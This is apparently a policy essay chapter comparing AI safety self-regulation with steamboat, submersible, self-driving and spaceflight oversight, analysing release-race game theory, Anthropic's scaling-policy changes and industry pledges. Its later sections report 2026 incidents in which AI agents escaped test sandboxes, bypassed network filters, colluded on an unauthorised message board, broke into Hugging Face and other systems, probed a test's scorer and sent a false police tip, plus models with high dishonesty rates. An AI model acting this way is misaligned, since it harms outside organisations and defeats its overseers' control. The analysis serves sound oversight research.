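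The Coast Guard board made 17 safety recommendations meant to strengthen oversight and close gaps in international policy, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster* reports that they went to the Coast Guard's commandant for review. The NTSB made four more and faulted the voluntary guidance for such vessels. It is too early to judge the results. The board's chairman asked for firmer oversight and a clear route for operators testing new designs, partly conceding OceanGate's complaint that the existing rules did not fit a new kind of vessel.

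### Self-driving test cars

In the 2010s, companies testing self-driving cars competed for investors and engineers as much as for passengers, and were judged largely on miles driven and cities entered. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, invited them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It suggested twelve topics, such as how a car detects objects and what it does when a system fails. The agency did not grade the assessments, and companies that published nothing faced no penalty.

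States could be stricter. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of sixteen Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Just as steamboat captains used to find more lenient districts, Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while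 its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other.

Uber relied on a safety driver to catch such failures. She was looking at her phone, and the investigators named that as the probable cause. But they also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It didn't publish its first self-assessment until that November, after the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

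In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, the serious ones within a day of learning of them. The order required disclosure but set no standard for how well a car must drive. The reports gave outsiders their first common list of crashes, but generally without the miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the list alone. Langlois and colleagues needed mileage figures to separate the effects of the two steamboat laws. NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025.

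A crash in San Francisco soon tested the order. On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's staff met officials the next day. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff had relied on a video of the crash to show what happened, that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

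California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. These fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise before it stopped funding the taxi business that December. The reporting duty made the omission an offence, but the permits gave the state more leverage because Cruise could not run its driverless cars there without them.

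### Commercial human spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The FAA could act only after a death, a serious injury or an event that came close to causing one. Congress meant the bar to last eight years but has extended it repeatedly, and in 2024 moved the end date to January 2028.

The argument for this "learning period" is serious. In 2004 the industry had hardly flown, and companies were planning very different craft, some of them capsules on top of rockets and others winged craft dropped from an aeroplane. A rule written for one design might have banned another for no good reason, as the steamboat law of 1838 did with rope steering. Passengers would also be choosing the risk for themselves, much like mountaineers. An operator must tell them in writing that the government has not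 certified the vehicle as safe, and they must give written consent.

In the next two decades, no paying passenger died on an American commercial spaceflight, but one test pilot did. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites, which built and tested the craft, for not guarding against a single human error. The next vehicle had a device to prevent early unlocking. Congress had hoped for this sort of learning, and it happened without a new passenger rule.

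The safety record of passenger spaceflight is still short. Even if the risk of a fatal accident were 7 percent per flight, far more than airline passengers would accept, about one industry in twenty would by luck complete forty passenger flights without a death. Spaceflight was also never free of regulation. The FAA licenses every launch to protect people on the ground, so engineers outside the company examine the vehicle. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule for its own astronauts before private customers flew in it.

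Voluntary standards have grown slowly. The FAA published recommended practices in 2014, and an industry committee has worked on standards since, but operators may ignore both. In a 2023 study for the FAA, RAND recommended that Congress let the bar expire. The bar ends on a set date rather than when the industry meets an agreed learning goal, so companies can always ask for a later date.

### How far the comparison holds

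Four of these five cases are well known because something went badly wrong. A writer looking for examples would find the same four even if dozens of other young industries had grown up without a regulator and avoided disaster. These four cases can show how a lack of oversight leads to harm, but not how often it does. Spaceflight, the exception, only slightly corrects this selection bias because it is a single case. The steamboat evidence is least affected because it covers one industry under a weak law and a strong one, including the years without disasters.

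| Case | Who bore most of the harm | Could an authority have refused permission beforehand? | First binding response to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Passengers and crew | Not effectively until 1852 | The weak law of 1838, 22 years after the first major explosion |
| Derivatives | Workers, homeowners and taxpayers | No, after the 2000 law | The Dodd-Frank Act, two years after the crash |
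| Titan | Passengers and the operator | Doubtful, in international waters | None when the official reports came out, two years later |
| Self-driving cars | Pedestrians | Yes in California, hardly in Arizona | Compulsory crash reports, three years after Tempe |
| Human spaceflight | A test pilot | Yes, but only to protect people on the ground | No new passenger-safety rule |

The spaceflight law relies on informed consent for passengers and on licensing to protect everyone else. The dangers that AI safety frameworks address would mostly affect people who had not agreed to the risk. By the logic of that law, AI developers should need a licence for those dangers, so spaceflight is a weaker precedent for leaving developers unregulated than it first appears. It is a better precedent for harms that customers knowingly accept.

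AI is in some ways harder to regulate than steamboats. A boiler explosion kills people nearby, and an inspector can examine the boiler in person. An AI model can do harm in another country or in an industry its developer has never dealt with, and anyone who has copied its weights can run it beyond the reach of the authority that approved it. Derivatives are the closest parallel, because their losses crossed borders and reached firms that had never traded them. Even a single small vessel, the Titan submersible, was able to escape national rules by operating offshore.

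Steamboats, self-driving cars and Titan also left wreckage, and investigators could usually tell what had failed. Steamboat inspectors improved their rules year by year as they learned from accidents. Langlois and colleagues, quoting an earlier historian, note that shocking disasters moved lawmakers more than any calculation of risk. AI accidents may help regulators less. Some harms would be hard to trace to a model, and a disaster obvious enough to make lawmakers pass a law might be far larger than a boiler explosion.

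If nobody yet knows how AI will fail, a standard written now could repeat the mistakes of the 1838 steamboat law. Congress got the details of that law wrong and left nobody in charge of correcting them. The 1852 law also had gaps, but the supervising inspectors began filling them with new rules before it took effect.

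## Competition, and whether AI firms keep their published commitments

An AI developer that delays a model it has doubts about can lose business to a less careful rival, much as careful steamboat owners did. A company may publish a sincere promise to wait and later find that it would lose more by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

### A release race between two firms

Suppose two developers each have a model that is ready to sell but not yet safe enough. If both delay to fix the problems, each earns 8. If one ships while the other waits, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. If both ship, they split the market and both suffer from the accidents that follow, so each earns 5. The table gives one firm's earnings, and the other firm faces the same choice.

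| | Rival delays | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm delays** | 8 | 3 |
| **Firm ships** | 10 | 5 |

The firm earns 2 more by shipping whether its rival delays (10 instead of 8) or ships (5 instead of 3). Each firm therefore ships regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each earns 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

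Publication can change the result if firms lose enough by shipping an unsafe model. Suppose both firms publish their test results, and a firm that ships an unsafe model loses an amount *p* through customers who leave, staff who resign or fines. Shipping now earns 10 − *p* if the rival delays and 5 − *p* if the rival ships, while delaying still earns 8 or 3. Delaying is therefore better only if *p* is more than 2. If *p* is 1, both firms still ship and each earns 4 instead of 5, without making anyone safer.

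The loss may also depend on what the rival does, because a firm that ships alongside everyone else can say that it followed normal practice. If the loss is 3 when a firm ships alone and 1 when both ship, each firm does best by copying the other. It delays if it expects the rival to delay (8 against 7) and ships if it expects the rival to ship (4 against 3). Two equally careful firms could then both ship because each expected the other to.

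Developers also meet again with every new model, which gives them a reason to cooperate even if publication does them no harm. Suppose each firm delays for as long as the other has always delayed, and both ship every time after the first breach. A firm that ships while the other delays gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. If it values each round at *w* times the one before, delaying is at least as good as shipping when 3*w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 2. This requires *w* to be at least 0.4, which is not a demanding condition. But the arrangement fails if the firms can't tell whether the other has delayed, so safety reports might do more good by letting rivals check on one another than by embarrassing anyone. The reports would then have to be reliable enough for a competitor to risk money on them.

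These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to everyone outside the two firms.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 safety framework that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). By version 2.2 of the framework, from May 2025, this promise had become a procedure that matched capability thresholds with safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

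If Anthropic could not put those protections in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible too, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete its weights. It would also monitor models in training, and if one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause the training until it had that security.

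A footnote to the section on changing the policy contained an exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, since Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

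Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The difference can be large. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, the industry recommendation would probably mean protecting the weights at about the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model.

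Anthropic kept three narrower commitments about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
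| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means, for now, that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to wait if it has no close rival or if all its rivals are careful. It makes no promise if at least one serious rival is careless, which is when the temptation to ship is strongest.

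Anthropic did add some duties in the new version. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies already create, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs, and its board and an outside trust must approve the report. By July the framework had reached version 3.4, which kept the appendix on competitors.

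### Why Anthropic changed it

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had done little to persuade other companies or governments. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the safeguards for the most dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

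Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change mainly as a correction of design mistakes. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky did not believe the company could protect its model weights from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something about as drastic. He also expected that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

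The old policy also affected the tests. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but such pressure is a serious problem for any framework of this type. The more severe the consequences of crossing a threshold, the more reason a company has to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove most of the consequences, so that staff could describe the risks candidly. An outside tester with no stake in the release could relieve the same pressure without removing the consequences.

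Karnofsky does not think a prisoner's dilemma is a good model of the situation. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. Any player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of another's restraint, so he presumably means that these companies would not cooperate over repeated rounds either. If he is right, a promise to wait for as long as others wait achieves little, and only a rule that binds every company would help.

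The old policy did influence Anthropic while its requirements were manageable. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on biological weapons without that policy or one very like it. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and they could see from the policy that the work mattered. The policy also led the company to limit how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a large set of model weights.

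In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, writes that since then, when staff have discussed loosening the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is unusually direct evidence that a public report can restrain a company from the inside, although Karnofsky is defending his employer's policy. He also says he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth all the effort.

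Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost to its business. So it kept the commitment while compliance was fairly cheap, and withdrew it before the expensive requirements applied. A firm in the race would be expected to do this, since it delays only while waiting costs it less than the penalty for shipping. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, also predicted it in July 2024. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing companies that pay for training would not tolerate the loss.

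### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics replying to Karnofsky said that the old policy had been more than a plan. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. A third objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Some also worried that if no leading company commits to showing that its models are safe before releasing them, releasing models without such proof will become standard practice.

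Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He pointed out that METR's original proposal had recommended escape clauses that would apply if careless companies rushed ahead. He also said he had always expected these policies to work by leading to regulation. But he conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

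Outside analysts also read the old text as a commitment. Williams and Freund describe it as one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, and call version 3.0 the most significant update so far. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He adds that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

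The footnote about careless rivals is a weaker defence of Anthropic than it may appear. It applied once another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the danger of one company pausing while others continue, and says that this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic used the general right to rewrite the policy that it had always reserved, not the exception in the footnote. It did not ignore a pause that its rules required, but it did remove the rule that people outside the company had most relied on.

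Gallagher says Anthropic could make the change more easily because it had written a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53. Karnofsky accepts that the revision may show regulators that companies won't take the most ambitious measures alone. He also agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies."

### Sixteen companies and their White House pledges

Anthropic changed a promise openly, and its reasons are on record, but outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept most of their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept them. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a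 programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The 16 companies scored worst on the pledge to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent across three indicators. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

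These scores measure public evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company could have kept a pledge without publishing anything about it, so the scores don't show that the average company broke 47 percent of its promises. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they guard their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so the pledge on weights may not suit them.

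A high score is also hard to interpret, because a company may have pledged to do what it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models and paid people to find flaws in them even if it had made no pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

The pledges were also easy to keep because the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that was slightly weaker than the best available. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

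### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, keeps a public list of releases that seem to contradict a company's own framework. Gallagher sets out three of them from 2025 and 2026. Midas chose these cases because they looked like failures, so they don't show how often companies keep their word. Midas's account also needs checking. For example, Gallagher writes that Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, but does not mention that version 3.0 of the company's framework still commits it to delay in two situations.

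In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. The introduction to OpenAI's safety report mentions activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 the company acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording unambiguous.

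Another weakness of OpenAI's interpretation is that the company, by its own account, has no robust way to evaluate whether a model can work independently for long periods. So even if the safeguards are required only for models with that ability, OpenAI can't be confident that they weren't needed, and a cautious developer would assume that they were.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these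 confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

That inference is plausible but circumstantial, since giving an existing model more time to think can also raise its scores. The framework's wording is a better argument, because a jump from 31.1 to 84.6 percent looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. Google may have kept its promise if it ran more evaluations, since the passage Gallagher quotes is about evaluating a model and not about publishing the results. But readers would then have only a spokesperson's statement that the evaluations took place.

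The xAI case is the simplest because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself, which seems right. If xAI had intended to exempt coding models, it could have said so in the framework.

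xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored just under the limit. Gallagher calls this "an honesty rate of 49%", but a score that satisfied the rule must mean that the model lied 49 percent of the time. A model just inside the limit still lied in about half of the tests, so a precise threshold doesn't guarantee a demanding one.

In all three cases the company interpreted its own rule after the fact, in its own favour, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute before the release. The outside criticism was well informed and relied on documents the companies had published, but the models stayed on the market. Gallagher doubts that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million will deter companies of this size, a doubt also raised in the Stanford critique. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was reportedly close to an annual run rate of $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

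### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, although no authority had told them to. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

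On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

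These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which every firm releases its models whatever happens. Some of them probably involved little sacrifice. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its big training run, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Giving up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra must have been a larger sacrifice, particularly with a competitor's new model already on sale.

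OpenAI's published framework may have contributed to its decision to tighten controls on Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Having a threshold written in advance gave staff a reason to stop and a term for it that outsiders understood. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public three weeks earlier, so OpenAI may well have tightened its controls without the framework.

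The scandal fits the timing of the August pauses better. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack publicly, on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. The cause of the September pause is less clear. The Press Trust of India links it to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to earlier incidents involving American government websites.

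GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of internal tests stopping a release. OpenAI could have released the model and described the weakness in its system card, as companies often do. But it reviewed the test results after a summer of break-ins, when regulators and senators were already asking questions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

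All three causes can work through the company's own interests. If OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to cause another break-in that would lower its payoff by 4, shipping would earn it 4 instead of 8 if Anthropic delayed, and −1 instead of 3 if Anthropic shipped. OpenAI would do better to wait in either case. A test result or a recent scandal can raise the expected loss above 2 without any published report. This explanation is only moderately reassuring, because it covers only accidents that people can trace to the developer.

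By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing down together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, for example to keep them from hacking. An internal team is to make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor is to assess it, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee both.

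Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement carried by Reuters. The companies, listed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a process for the monitoring by then. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

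Wang and colleagues proposed judging a voluntary commitment by whether it is precise, whether it suits the companies that make it, and whether the public can verify it.

The Accord has become more precise since December. Its requirement that a company have an outside auditor by the end of the year is a clearer test than most of the 2023 pledges allowed. The January items are vaguer, because the statement does not define how good the minimum standards must be. The January date is also only an aim, so a company whose committee first meets in March will not have broken a promise. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

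The Accord suits most of its signatories fairly well because they train frontier models. It suits Nvidia less well, because Nvidia mainly sells chips but has accepted the same four layers as OpenAI. Crowell & Moring also note that the signatories claim to speak for companies "training and deploying frontier models." Far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it is not yet clear whether the deployers will follow the Accord.

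The Accord is weak on verification. The auditor and the internal team report to a committee of the company's own board, and neither law firm mentions any duty to publish the findings. A company could choose to publish the auditor's name, instructions and conclusions. If it doesn't, anyone who repeats the study by Wang and colleagues in 2027 will again be unable to tell whether a company did nothing or did the work without disclosing it.

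Companies also face little pressure to keep the promise. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". His administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and the Accord states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Signatories that break the promise therefore face little threat of legislation from the White House. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a more plausible source of pressure, because it is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might give the FTC grounds for a case.

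The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Both firms in the race would be better off if they could agree to delay, and the public might be safer. But antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court may find it hard to distinguish a safety pact from a cartel. A law requiring the delay would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

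## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 showed about self-reporting

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations without being told to. These incidents are a harder test of self-reporting than a disputed promise, because each happened at a particular time and affected someone who could contradict the company's account.

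In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had told the models to hack, but only inside an isolated test environment, and they got out.

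Bowen and colleagues, who recommend such tests, had worried that someone might steal the unprotected model. At OpenAI, the models caused the damage without being stolen.

### How long the companies took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, having detected the attack itself | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
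| An OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently after the July attack | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | By 23 September | OpenAI told the government; the press reported it |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press; Google then confirmed it |

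OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after tracing it, which is fast for bad news. The delay came earlier, during the week when OpenAI didn't know it was involved. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by itself. OpenAI noticed only well after that, when the FBI already knew, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

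A developer can report only the incidents it notices, so one that monitors its models badly will have fewer to report and may look safer than one that monitors them well. A legal deadline doesn't solve this problem. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

Disclosure took much longer in the Australian case. OpenAI told the government 84 days after its agent had entered the health statistics portal. Either OpenAI found the intrusion in July and waited weeks to report it, or it found it in early September and reported promptly, having missed it all summer. Late detection would be nearly as worrying as late reporting, because the agent entered the portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Had OpenAI noticed at once, it would have had three weeks to tighten its controls before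 that attack.

Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the break-ins happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, so the earliest was at least three months old. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them itself. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face scandal influenced the disclosure, perhaps by prompting the company to search its records.

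Google's case shows that a company's silence is weak evidence of safety. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, and warned that similar events might have happened elsewhere. Google had had an incident in May, which it confirmed in September after a press report. Anyone who compared the companies by their disclosures in July would have rated Google safer than the two that had disclosed incidents. Many players in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game made the same mistake of judging silence too generously.

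More cases came out in the autumn. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at the code repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In one incident, agents got administrator access to important systems at OpenAI itself, including the one that stores its passwords.

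In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October the press reported that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The total number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI has told California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI gave the number in its answers to an investigator, so readers of its system cards could not have known how often it lost control of its agents.

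### What earlier reports had warned of

Several public documents had described the behaviour behind the break-ins. METR, for example, had reported frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks before it and other models attacked Hugging Face.

There had also been a warning in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. In its February report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had conceded that its safeguards against misalignment might look inadequate.

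Outside readers objected to the February report, but OpenAI kept the model on sale. The other warnings were harder for an outsider to use. Even if Hugging Face had read METR's post, it would have had no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI, because the post described a tendency of the model and didn't identify a target. Hugging Face could only have strengthened its defences against all attackers. A customer could have bought a different model, but that wouldn't have protected Hugging Face from tests inside OpenAI.

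People at OpenAI could have made the best use of these warnings, because they knew when the tests would run and could have improved the isolation or the monitoring beforehand. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the danger of models cheating their way through a company's own infrastructure had been a focus of the job and one reason for leaving to found a security company.

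The right warning is easy to pick out afterwards. System cards describe many kinds of bad behaviour, most of which haven't led to a break-in, and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. But OpenAI's managers were about to switch the filters off, which gave them a more specific reason for care than the published warnings did.

California's officials could not rely on SB 53 to learn about the attack either. The attack did not meet the law's high threshold for reporting, which had worried Singer and Phillips-Robins, and according to KQED, the law explicitly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

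### The August reports

On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, published detailed reports on the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

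The outside investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI had said that the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If OpenAI had published only its first account, other developers might have responded by hiding test answers more carefully, which might not remove the agents' reason to break in.

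These reports are probably the best example so far of what voluntary disclosure can do. They came out 44 days after the attack ended, whereas the official reports on the Titan submersible took two years. No AI law required them, and they contained far more detail than an incident form would have.

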